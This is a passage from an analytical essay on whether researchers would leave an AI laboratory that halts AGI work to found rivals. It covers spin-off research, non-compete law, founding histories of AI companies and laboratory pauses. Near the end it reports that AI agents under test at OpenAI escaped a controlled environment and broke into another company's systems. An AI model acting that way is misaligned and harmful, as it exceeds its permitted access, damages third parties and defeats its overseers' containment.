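The figure of four in 40 probably makes the spin-offs look better than they were. The score is lower for firms that make many sizes of drive, as Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge, so a young firm with one product can easily outscore a parent with several. The regression results suggest that spin-offs inherited less from their parents. Over its life, a spin-off scored 0.14 higher than a start-up without industry insiders among its founders. When the parent's score was 0.23 higher, a typical difference between firms, the spin-off's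 score was only about 0.03 higher. Having worked in the industry at all therefore mattered much more than having worked at one of its better firms.

It is also hard to tell whether founders owed their success to what they learned at their old firm or to their own talent. Strong firms hire strong engineers, who might have built good drives wherever they had worked before. Agarwal and colleagues say they could not separate what founders brought with them from how fast they learned afterwards.

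Franco and Filson's *Spin-outs* (2006) studied the same industry. According to Klepper and Thompson's summary, it found that firms with better technology produced spin-offs at a higher rate, even after allowing for size, but that those spin-offs survived no longer than others and possibly for less time. This does not flatly contradict Agarwal and colleagues, who found that spin-offs inherit know-how and that firms with more of it survive longer. But *Spin-outs* directly tested whether spin-offs from parents with better technology survive longer, and did not find that they do.

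Evidence from other industries is mixed. In cars, tyres, semiconductors and law firms, successful parent firms had more successful spin-offs, but in lasers they did not. These studies often measure success by how long a firm survives or by its market share, both of which depend on much besides technology. The statistics support the claim that leavers carry useful knowledge more strongly than the claim that leavers from the most advanced firm become especially strong competitors.

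Firms strong in technology or in market pioneering were more likely to produce spin-offs, but firms strong in both produced fewer than those two effects would suggest. This may be the most relevant result for a stop, although the statistical support for the combined effect is borderline. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation is that engineers become frustrated and leave when a firm develops something and then does not use it. Unhappy employees of Seagate and Miniscribe started Conner Peripherals after both companies had developed a 3.5-inch drive and decided not to sell it. Quantum and Control Data kept their people by setting up subsidiaries to make the new products. A laboratory that stops would have much unused knowledge and could not offer its engineers a subsidiary in which to use it.

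Some knowledge is hard to transfer even when the right people move. Ganco (2013), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, found that complexity hinders the spread of semiconductor knowledge when inventors move to rival firms. Hoetker and Agarwal (2007), in *Death Hurts, But It Isn't Fatal*, studied disk-drive firms that had left the industry and found that other companies replicated their knowledge more successfully when they could use the original firm as a working template. A stop would remove part of that template, because the old laboratory would no longer be training models for anyone to imitate, though the six would still remember how it used to work.

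### Non-compete clauses

An employer can try to keep this knowledge out of a rival's hands with a non-compete clause, a contract provision that bars a former employee from working for or founding a competitor for some time. *Non-compete Agreements*, by Marx and Fleming, reviews how these clauses work. In a survey of 1,029 members of an engineers' association, the clauses usually lasted one or two years, and nearly half the respondents said an employer had asked them to sign one. An employer can seldom tell whether someone has broken a non-disclosure agreement, which only forbids revealing secrets, but can much more easily find out where that person works.

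In the United States, each state decides whether to enforce noncompete clauses, and most do if the terms, especially the duration, are reasonable. California has refused since the nineteenth century, under a law that, with a few exceptions, voids any contract restraining a person from "a lawful profession, trade, or business". The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, before it took effect.

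States that enforce non-competes differ from California in many other ways, so a simple comparison can't isolate the effect of the law. Michigan provides a better test because it lifted its ban on non-competes by accident. The ban dated from 1905, but in March 1985 the legislature passed an antitrust reform that repealed it along with other old statutes. A Michigan employment lawyer later recalled, "We backed our way into it," and more than twenty pages of legislative analysis never mention non-competes.

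Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, a draft of an article published in 2009, used patents to follow 98,468 inventors. All of them had patented before Michigan began enforcing noncompete agreements in 1985, either in Michigan or in one of ten states that continued to refuse enforcement. The researchers counted a job change when an inventor's successive patents belonged to different companies, and found 27,478 such moves within states. They then compared the change in mobility in Michigan after 1985 with the change in the other states, so that a nationwide trend would not distort the result.

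After 1985, the mobility of Michigan's inventors levelled off while it kept rising in other states. Marx and Fleming's later review puts the relative fall at 8.1%. The 2008 draft had put it at 19.8% for inventors outside the car industry, so the size of the effect depends a good deal on the statistical model. Even the larger figure means that four-fifths of the moves that would otherwise have happened still did.

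The effect was stronger than average for specialists. Michigan workers with highly specialised skills were twice as likely to stay with their employers once non-compete clauses became enforceable, probably because only competitors wanted their skills. Researchers who know how to train frontier models are specialists of this kind, so a non-compete might deter them from leaving more than it deterred the typical inventor.

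Non-compete clauses work mostly without lawsuits. Marx interviewed 52 people who held patents in speech recognition and found that a quarter of those who had signed a non-compete and then changed jobs left the industry. No former employer had sued any of those who left the industry. Mueller, in *Non-Compete Agreements and Labor Allocation Across Product Markets*, found the same tendency among 600,000 American inventors, who were 25% more likely to move to another industry after their state strengthened enforcement of non-competes. After a stop, this would be a good outcome, since researchers who move to another industry take their knowledge out of frontier AI.

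Inventors can also move to another state. In *Regional disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) found that after 1985 Michigan lost inventors to states that did not enforce non-competes, and that the effect was strongest for those whose work had the most impact. The relative risk of emigration after 1985 was 1.35 in Michigan and 0.68 in the comparison states (1 would mean no difference). California is a particularly good refuge because its courts can refuse to apply a non-compete signed elsewhere, as one did in 1998 for an employee of a Maryland firm. OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in San Francisco, so their researchers need not move.

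A rich company can pay to get around a noncompete clause. Nortel paid Motorola $11 million to release an executive, and Google hired Vic Gundotra from Microsoft on the understanding that he would first spend a year away from the industry. A year's salary would be a small expense for an investor ready to fund a frontier training run, though a year's delay might matter more in a field that moves as fast as AI.

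These figures all concern people who change employers, and the evidence on founding is less consistent. Marx and Fleming cite work by Stuart and Sorenson on biotechnology, where enforcing non-competes reduced the number of new firms that appeared after a company was sold or went public. Carlino (2021), in *Do Non-Compete Covenants Influence State Startup Activity?*, re-examined Michigan and found that enforcement had no effect on the rate at which new businesses appeared. His data cover start-ups of every kind, few of them founded by engineers leaving a rival, so a large fall in high-technology spin-offs could go undetected. Carlino also cites a study by Starr and colleagues in which stronger enforcement was associated with fewer spin-offs inside the parent's industry relative to those outside it.

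### Recent studies of AI staff

Research on the movement of AI workers has mostly examined how hiring them affects established companies. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) traced AI employees into 3,502 listed American companies, estimated the resulting knowledge spillover for each year from 2010 to 2023, and associated the productivity gains with flat, lean firms. A six-person company would also be flat and lean, but the sample includes none that small. *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) maps moves between firms, on the premise that where a company's AI staff come from may matter as well as how many it has. Neither study isolates people who left to found a rival, let alone those who left because their employer had stopped developing AGI.

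*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) makes a legal argument that is closer to the six. It argues that non-disclosure agreements and trade-secret law may protect specific information but do not prevent general methods and tacit expertise from spreading as researchers change jobs. Agarwal and colleagues' disk-drive results make this plausible, but nobody has yet made the same measurements for AI founders.

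### From disk drives to frontier AI

The firms in these studies split over profit, and two differences would make a split more likely after a laboratory stops because of danger. Investors have reason to doubt people who leave to make a product that their company rejected because it would not sell. But if a laboratory stops because its model is alarmingly capable, investors who doubt the danger would take the announcement almost as a recommendation. The new firm would also have one fewer competitor as long as the laboratory kept to its stop, whereas Seagate could change its mind and sell 3.5-inch drives against Conner.

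The danger of AGI also discourages some researchers from leaving. An engineer who was only fairly confident in a smaller disk drive could leave to build it with a clear conscience, because being wrong would not endanger lives. A researcher who is only fairly confident that a stop is a mistake might stay, which should reduce the number of leavers.

Spin-offs' long survival does not show that their founders judge danger well. Disk-drive founders who misjudged the market went bankrupt, so the industry's survival statistics reflect that kind of mistake. But a founder who misjudges the danger of an AI system could prosper for years, because most of the harm would fall on other people and might come all at once.

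The need for capital is the strongest reason to expect fewer splits in AI than in these industries. Two or three engineers could start a disk-drive company, whereas training frontier models takes billions of dollars' worth of computers. In Klepper and Thompson's model, a higher founding cost makes a spin-off less likely whatever the parent firm's age. If the founding cost in the earlier example were 20 instead of 10, the engineer would not resign even over a complete halt, because the squared gap would be only 16.

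But only the cost that founders bear themselves matters. Founders in cars and semiconductors could rarely pay for their own firms, so they raised money from suppliers, customers, relatives and venture capitalists. Agarwal and colleagues argue that a well-known former employer makes this easier, because investors who cannot judge a new technology judge the founders' background instead. High costs would therefore stop most junior researchers from founding a frontier project, but would be much less likely to stop a senior researcher whom investors already wanted to back.

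## AI companies founded by departing researchers

At least six AI companies began when senior researchers left an established laboratory or outsiders hired them away from one. Two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, are now frontier developers, meaning they train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These cases show how founders justify leaving and how much they can achieve with what they know, but not whether a decision to stop makes people leave, because none of the original laboratories had decided to stop.

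| Company | Disagreement | Had the old laboratory stopped? | Who moved | Time to the frontier | Effect on caution elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2015) | Founders feared Google's control of AGI | No | Ilya Sutskever from Google, among others | About five years | Gave Google a serious competitor |
| Anthropic (2021) | Founders thought OpenAI's leaders took the risks too lightly | No | Seven founders, including OpenAI's vice president of research | About two years | Disputed |
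| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | Sutskever distrusted OpenAI's chief executive | No | OpenAI's former chief scientist and two co-founders | No model yet | None visible |
| Thinking Machines (2025) | No public dispute over safety | No | OpenAI's former technology chief and about 30 people from several rivals | First model after 17 months, below the frontier | None visible |
| Ineffable Intelligence (2026) | Founder doubted that language models could surpass human knowledge | No | David Silver, then four former DeepMind colleagues | Not there yet | Too early to tell |
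| Discovery Loop (2026) | None stated | No | Four senior Google researchers | Not there yet | Too early to tell |

The times to reach the frontier are approximate, because there is no agreed definition of the frontier. OpenAI's time ends with GPT-3, the language model it released in 2020. Anthropic's ends with the first version of its model Claude, which existed before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

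### OpenAI and the fear of Google

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk about whether anybody could stop humanity from developing AI. "I think the answer is almost definitely not," he wrote, and if it was going to happen anyway, he wanted someone other than Google to do it first. He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" and expected to recruit many of the top 50 or so researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff could earn as much as at a start-up. The email appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*.

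Altman wrote this privately, before the company existed and long before anyone sued over it, so it is better evidence of his motives than the founders' later statements in court. The six dissenters in the hypothetical laboratory could use the same argument. Anyone who believes that AI can't be stopped will think that halting work at one laboratory just lets another take the lead, no matter how alarming the test results are.

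Musk gave his own account eleven years later, when he testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that he traced OpenAI's founding to an argument with Google's co-founder Larry Page, who had called him a "specieist" for putting humanity's survival above that of AI. Musk said that Google, which had bought the AI laboratory DeepMind in 2014, had all the money, computers and talent. Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* adds that, according to OpenAI's co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, Musk feared that DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, "could create an AGI dictatorship".

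Altman testified that Musk had pushed for a controlling stake in OpenAI or a merger with Tesla, and had wanted his children to inherit that control, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). OpenAI says Musk left when he did not get a majority of the shares and full control. In both Musk's and Altman's accounts, the dispute was over who would control AGI. Musk later founded a competitor, xAI. In May 2026 the judge adopted an advisory jury's verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported, but the dismissal doesn't settle what either man wanted in 2015.

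OpenAI only partly fits the definition of a spin-off, because neither Altman nor Musk had worked at Google. Its technical knowledge came from the people it recruited. The Decoder reported that Musk testified he had poached Sutskever from Google and that Page never spoke to Musk again. According to Transformer, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make everyone at OpenAI "massive counteroffers" to kill the company. OpenAI survived, and by 2026 it was worth $852 billion. Its history gives little support to the idea that a laboratory can keep its dissenters by paying them more.

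OpenAI was sometimes cautious as it grew. In 2019 it withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, according to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026). But its success made a field with one dominant company competitive, and some of its own staff went on to found rival companies.

### Anthropic's departure from OpenAI

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3. He explained why he left at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* in early 2025. In 2019 and 2020, he and several colleagues had been measuring how models improved with more computing power and data, a pattern known as scaling laws. The models they measured cost $1,000 or $10,000 to train. They forecast that models would keep improving as training costs rose to $100 million, $1 billion or $10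 billion.

Amodei said that OpenAI's leaders broadly accepted this forecast but disagreed with his group about how to act on it. His group concluded that such an important technology needed very careful development, and felt that the leadership was not "taking these things seriously". Sohail, relaying a Business Insider interview, quotes another Anthropic co-founder, Ben Mann, as saying that "safety wasn't the top priority there". Both men have a company to promote, and Amodei declined to go into detail, so these statements are good evidence of how Anthropic's founders explain their departure but weaker evidence of how OpenAI behaved.

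They left at the end of 2020, and Anthropic had seven co-founders. The group had published the main scaling results that January, so the idea was already public, but Amodei recalls that many people inside and outside OpenAI did not believe it. The founders had confidence that the method worked at scale, and they had the experience of building GPT-3. The six researchers in the invented example would have the same advantage.

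Anthropic produced a competitive model in less than two years, and had a version of Claude before ChatGPT came out. Amodei says the company delayed the release by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was and whether it wanted "to be the ones to kind of kick off a race". OpenAI then released ChatGPT, and the race began anyway. Anthropic only delayed the release of one product, which is less than a stop, but a company's decision to stop would also bind only that company.

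Anthropic may have contributed to the race even though it delayed releasing its chatbot. The Atlantic reported in November 2023 that leaders at OpenAI, the company Anthropic's founders had left, rushed out ChatGPT after hearing that Anthropic was building a chatbot.

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they wanted AI built more carefully. Their departure added another company building AI at the frontier, and at the end of 2026 Anthropic is one of the three leading developers, alongside OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

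### The "Race to the Top"

Amodei defends this result by arguing that Anthropic makes its competitors more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he restates this argument, which he has long called the "Race to the Top". He claims that a company that builds AI responsibly can make the total risk lower than if the company did not exist. He argues that competitors can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and that its reputation attracts researchers, so competitors have to match its practices to keep their own. He also argues that its published analyses of risk help the public supervise the whole industry.

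As an example of how companies compete for researchers, Amodei writes that many recruits join Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice.

Amodei also concedes the main point against him, which is that "being ahead also accelerates the field", even though it gives a company more influence over the others. He admits to mistakes in handling this tension but argues that Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall. He notes that the company has at times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission.

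A new AI company that is safer than its competitors still raises the total risk unless it reduces theirs enough to compensate. As an invented example, suppose two companies each have an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, for a total risk of 19%. If a third company with a 5% chance joins them and has no effect on the others, the total rises to 23%. To bring it back to 19%, the newcomer has to reduce each competitor's risk from 10% to about 7.7%. If the newcomer also has a 10% chance, it has to reduce theirs to about 5.1%. If its entry makes competitors rush, it has to offset that added risk too.

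Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI might show which company behaves better, but it can't show whether the public is safer with both than it would have been with one. The two companies influence each other, and nobody can observe a world in which Anthropic's founders stayed at OpenAI. The comparison therefore proves less than Amodei suggested when he told the Council on Foreign Relations that the companies are almost a "side-by-side experiment" in two ways of doing things.

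#### Evidence for the influence on competitors

Amodei's best example is the responsible scaling policy, a set of commitments to tighten security and safeguards as models reach more dangerous levels of ability. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and he says the other companies followed within a few months. They did publish similar policies, but the British government was then asking leading developers to set out their safety policies before its AI safety summit that November, so it may deserve some of the credit. Internal messages from OpenAI and Google about why they wrote their policies would help show how much influence Anthropic and the government each had.

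Anthropic has also published its research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and on constitutional AI, a method of training a model to follow written principles. One way to test this part of the argument is to check whether competitors use these methods in the models they release. If a competitor copied a method that also improved its product, that would be weak evidence for the Race to the Top. The evidence would be much stronger if a competitor accepted a disadvantage, such as a delayed release, because Anthropic had done so.

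Some evidence supports the claim about recruitment. Lazzaro (2024) reported that distrust of OpenAI might be helping Anthropic and others attract researchers, and Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*, described a "one-sided talent war" in Anthropic's favour. Mann has said that his staff turn down offers from Meta because the best they could do there is make money, while at Anthropic they could affect "the future of humanity".

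But Anthropic also pays extremely well. Amodei has worried that new staff come for the money, and The Next Web's *Anthropic pays AI's biggest salaries* relays the reply that his company pays the most. A competitor that loses a researcher to higher pay learns nothing about safety. Even a researcher who moves because of safety concerns leaves the old laboratory with one fewer person arguing for caution. Separating these effects would require surveying researchers who had offers from several companies and checking whether the companies they rejected changed anything.

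Competition for recruits also has little influence on companies that hire from elsewhere. Amodei described the Chinese company DeepSeek as the first in its country to match the engineering of the leading American companies, and it does not compete with them for the same researchers. DeepSeek's rise weakens the charge that Anthropic made the frontier more crowded, since it suggests that this would have happened even if nobody had left OpenAI.

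#### Evidence against it

Critics think that OpenAI has influenced Anthropic, rather than the reverse. A post listed on the Effective Altruism Forum page *What could be more topical on the EAF* accuses Anthropic's leaders of misleading people, repeatedly shifting their positions towards OpenAI's, and lobbying to kill or weaken regulation. Comparing the two companies' policies over time could show which one moved more towards the other. If it was Anthropic, competition would be lowering the more careful company's standards.

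The report about ChatGPT suggests another test of the split, which is whether OpenAI moved up releases or cut short safety tests because of Anthropic. If OpenAI's records show that it did, that harm can be weighed against the policies the split inspired. Musk's lawsuit has already made many of OpenAI's early emails public, and later cases could do the same for emails since 2021.

Anthropic has probably spread some safety practices, but it has also added a strong competitor to the field. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to say which is larger.

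Amodei writes in his essay that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first, though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He now favours pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without halting it. The founders of both successful companies have therefore argued, eleven years apart, that a halt would not work. A researcher who opposed a laboratory's decision to stop and left could quote either of them, and could sincerely promise to run a more careful company than any competitor.

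### Sutskever and Murati leave OpenAI

Sutskever testified in May 2026 that he had spent about a year gathering evidence for OpenAI's board that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying," according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). He voted to remove Altman in November 2023 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) the next year. His distrust of Altman explains why he might have wanted to leave OpenAI, but not necessarily why he founded a new company.

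SSI raised $1 billion in 2024 and had raised $7 billion by August 2026, according to Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026). The chip maker Nvidia took a substantial stake in July 2026, although SSI had no product. *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026) reported that the money would let the company increase its computing power tenfold within a year. Sutskever had earlier suggested that SSI might release nothing until it had found a much better way to make powerful AI safe and controllable. By late August the press expected a first model soon, but no release had been reported by early December.

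The name Safe Superintelligence (SSI) does not prove that the company's model will be safer. Globes describes a system that would keep learning from its users, and quotes an expert, Eliabayev, who warns that constant learning might change the model "in an unexpected way". So far, SSI's funding shows that investors will give billions of dollars to a well-known researcher who has no product to sell.

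Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, had a similar personal dispute. In video testimony she said that Altman had "undermined" her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Her company, Thinking Machines Lab, says it exists because businesses want AI they can adapt to their own needs. By its launch in February 2025 it had hired about 30 researchers and engineers from OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and other competitors, according to the encyclopedia article *Thinking Machines Lab*. A new company can therefore combine knowledge from several laboratories. The invented six could likewise recruit from laboratories that had never stopped.

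Investors put $2 billion into Thinking Machines in July 2025, then a record for a first funding round, at a valuation of $12 billion. The company released its first model, Inkling, a year later. Ghaffary (2026), in *Murati's Thinking Machines releases first AI model for broad use*, quotes the company's admission that Inkling "is not the strongest model available today, closed or open". Thinking Machines trained Inkling from scratch, but the last phase of training used data from existing open models, including one from the Chinese company Moonshot. So a newcomer can fill some of the gaps in its knowledge by using models that anyone can download.

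The company had a famous founder, a team from leading laboratories and $2 billion, but it did not produce a frontier model in 17 months. It is unclear whether it was trying to. Axios reported that it was concentrating on customisation and was already training more powerful models.

### Founders who go back

Thinking Machines has also had trouble keeping its founders. Andrew Tulloch left for Meta in late 2025. In January 2026 two more co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI with Sam Schoenholz, another member of the founding team. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) cites an unnamed former OpenAI researcher who knew people at Thinking Machines. The researcher thought money mattered most, because OpenAI was offering "insane packages", but also mentioned frustration over the direction of Thinking Machines'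 products, though that had since eased.

Kahn and Goldman also point to computing power. Established companies buy so many chips that Nvidia serves them first, and they have been building their own data centres. A new company has no customers to serve, so it can use most of its computers for research, but it may struggle to get enough of them. Google and Meta can also give researchers shares that they can sell within months, whereas a founder's stake in a new company may eventually be worth billions or nothing.

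These are reported motives, and the people who left have said little themselves. But Lilian Weng, the fourth co-founder to leave within a year, said that the role was taking a toll on her health and that she wanted a more focused job. Days later, she was reported to be rejoining OpenAI to work on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*.

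After returning to OpenAI, both Zoph and Metz left again. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* reported that Zoph had gone by the summer, and Metz moved to Meta in August, according to Axios. SSI had already lost its chief executive, Daniel Gross, to Meta in 2025.

A spin-off's money and knowledge therefore do not guarantee that it will become a lasting rival. After a stop, though, a spin-off's struggles would do little to help the old laboratory. The founders could not return to their former jobs, because the laboratory would no longer be doing that work. They would probably join the laboratory's competitors instead, bringing their knowledge to companies that already had the computers to use it.

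Departing researchers would bring technical knowledge, judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists, as Axios notes. Researchers say they choose employers partly for pay, but also for computing power, the freedom to follow their own technical approach, and whether a company's leaders will use their power responsibly. A laboratory that stops might therefore keep people who trust its leaders.

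Some researchers also expect AI to take over much of their work soon, and think their skills will never again be worth as much as they are now. They would therefore lose a lot from even a temporary stop. A one-year pause would take up half the remaining time of someone who expects to be in demand for two more years, compared with a twentieth for someone who expects 20.

### The companies founded in 2026

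David Silver, who helped build DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo, left in January 2026 to run Ineffable Intelligence in London. He had publicly disagreed with the mainstream of the field, arguing in a DeepMind podcast in April 2025 that large language models are limited by what humans already know, and that surpassing it would take "a different type of method", in which AI learns from its own trial and error. His motive for leaving is known only secondhand. *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves* (Kahn, 2026) cites a person familiar with his thinking, who said Silver wanted to return to the "awe and wonder" of the hardest problems in AI.

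Ineffable raised $1.1 billion in April, Europe's largest first funding round, at a valuation of $5 billion. In September it added six "cofounders", four of them former DeepMind colleagues (Kahn, 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). Departures can thus continue for months after a company is founded, so a laboratory that had stopped AGI development could not assume that everyone who meant to leave had gone in the first week.

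Silver's case resembles the ordinary spin-offs in which an expert leaves to try an approach that colleagues undervalue. It is also limited evidence of how much inherited knowledge helps a new company. If he is right that superintelligence needs a different method, the details of how DeepMind trains its language models may help him little. The six would be continuing the old method, so they could use nearly everything they remembered.

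Discovery Loop began on 5 August 2026, when Jeff Dean, Oriol Vinyals, Quoc Le and Sanjay Ghemawat left Google. Dean and Vinyals had been leading Gemini, Google's main family of AI models, and Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind shakeup*, notes that they quit on the day Google named a new head for the next version. In his announcement, which the investor Jacobs republished, Dean described the company's mission as automating machine learning, science and engineering. He was later asked at Stanford what he could do outside Google that he couldn't do inside it. Liu (2026), in *"只失业了一秒钟"，Jeff Dean离开谷歌后首谈创业*, reports that he answered without criticising Google, saying that everyone in a small company can concentrate on one goal, and that a small team with enough money can now rent the computing power that only giants like Google used to have.

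Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, reportedly met all four several times to try to keep them. When that failed, Google's parent company, Alphabet, became one of the first investors in Discovery Loop, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised the new company. Discovery Loop had secured $1.2 billion by 2 December, according to The Korea Daily's *Discovery Loop* (2026). It is too early to judge the company's research.

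Anthropic was itself founded by departing researchers, and some of its former researchers have since founded another such company, Mirendil. Mirendil is also too new to show whether such a departure creates a lasting rival.

The newer companies may make it harder for the older ones to be cautious. Discovery Loop plans to use automated research to improve its own AI first, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*. Three months after the company was founded, Amodei published an essay calling for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would have to cover companies like Discovery Loop as well as the established laboratories, or researchers who disliked the limits could move to the newer companies.

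Discovery Loop also depends on Google for computing power, which gives Google some influence over its former employees. A laboratory that stopped could refuse to supply computing power to its former staff. The refusal would matter only if they could not rent it elsewhere, and Dean said at Stanford that a well-funded team can now do so.

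## What staff did when AI laboratories tried to change course

The founders of Anthropic, Safe Superintelligence and the other new companies left laboratories that had no plans to stop. On a few occasions since 2023, though, the people in charge of a frontier laboratory have changed its course, or promised to, while their researchers had good offers elsewhere. These cases come closest to a direct test of what staff would do after a stop. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed a board decision by threatening to leave. In 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for safety reasons, and that year's best-known protests by researchers called for the industry to slow down.

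### Five days at OpenAI

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it, and made Mira Murati interim chief executive. Greg Brockman, whom the board had also removed as its chairman, resigned that day, and three senior researchers, including the director of research, Jakub Pachocki, resigned that night. Investors and executives spent the weekend pressing the directors to take Altman back. Late on Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch, as interim chief executive.

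Within hours Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team there. On Monday OpenAI employees published an open letter warning that they might join this team unless the directors reinstated both men and then resigned. They said Microsoft had promised them all jobs. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed, including Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday OpenAI announced that Altman would return under a new board, including only one of the directors who had dismissed him.

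In terms of Clark, Golder and Golder's exit game, the board needed the staff more than it needed Altman gone. The staff's threat to move to Microsoft was believable because Microsoft had the computers and already held a licence to OpenAI's technology short of AGI, so they could have continued much of the same work with much of the same code. They also had money at stake, because the crisis put in doubt a planned sale of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

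The board had not proposed to halt anything, so the employees were not taking a position on whether to stop. The law firm WilmerHale, which reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that the cause was a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety or the pace of development. OpenAI's new leadership had reason to welcome that finding, but Sutskever's later testimony about Altman's honesty also supports it. Safety was still part of the dispute over trust. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

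An employee could want Sam Altman back at OpenAI and still favour slower development. Jakub Pachocki resigned over Altman's dismissal in 2023, and three years later, as OpenAI's chief scientist, he defended a pause in training when speaking to reporters.

The crisis also involved a much larger share of staff than the invented case. More than 90% of OpenAI's staff signed the letter, whereas the six dissenters make up 3% of their laboratory. Six resignations would not force a board to back down, so the six would have to leave to get their way. The OpenAI crisis shows the danger to a board that orders a stop when most of its staff oppose it.

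OpenAI's board could have refused to give in. According to the employees' letter, the directors had told executives that allowing the company to be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". But if the directors had held out and the staff had carried out their threat to leave, most of OpenAI's employees would have reassembled at Microsoft within weeks, where they could have continued their work even if the company had closed.

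### Anthropic's promise to halt

Raemon advised winning people over to a pause before one became necessary. A laboratory can try to do this by publishing the conditions under which it would stop, so that anyone who takes a job there knows about them. Anthropic did so in its responsible scaling policy of September 2023, which committed it to pause training more capable models whenever it could not meet the precautions for their level of danger. Anthropic made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

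Anthropic rewrote the policy in October 2024. It still committed to pausing training if it lacked the security a model required, but it could now use temporary substitutes for some precautions. It also widened the exception so that it might lower its own requirements if any other developer reached the same level of danger without comparable safeguards, reasoning that it would then add little to the total risk.

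In February 2026 Anthropic removed its pledge to halt. The Straits Times' *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026) summarises the company's argument that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe overall. In 2023 only something like a rogue state could release Anthropic from the pledge, but by 2026 the existence of ordinary competitors was enough for the company to drop it.

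The removal is evidence for the prediction that managers who think ahead will avoid a stop. But the rivals in Anthropic's argument already existed, and the company did not say it feared that its own staff would found another. The removal therefore supports the general point about competition better than the specific point about staff leaving to found a rival.

In November, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That is weaker than the company's first policy, which tied a pause to precautions that an outsider could check. The new assurance depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe at the time, so a researcher deciding whether to join could not tell from it when the work might end.

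### What OpenAI paused in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI also found early evidence that an unreleased model called Astra might be dangerously good at hacking. On 18 August it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

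The main measure was a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models that OpenAI intended to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for success. Other work stopped for longer or not at all, as OpenAI explained in August and in a second statement, *Path to Astra* (2026), on 1 September.

| Work at OpenAI | What happened to it | When it resumed |
|---|---|---|
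| Research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access | Paused straight after the July incident | Case by case, under new controls |
| Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Paused for two weeks | Before 18 August |
| The largest planned reinforcement learning run, for future versions of Astra | On hold | 28 August |
| Some smaller experimental training runs | Held back | Still on hold on 1 September |
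| Smaller-scale training and evaluations | Continued after the two weeks, under stricter controls | |
| Other research and products for customers | Continued | |

The exact dates of the two weeks are uncertain. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not answer when journalists asked when the slowdown had begun. OpenAI later wrote only that the pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which places it between July and the announcement on 18 August. The company did not mention pausing pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

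Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that this partial stop was the first time OpenAI had paused any of its AI development over safety. Forlini notes that OpenAI had already committed to something similar in its safety policy, which required it to pause development once a model reached a "critical" level of hacking ability, until it had worked out further safeguards. On 7 August OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached that level.

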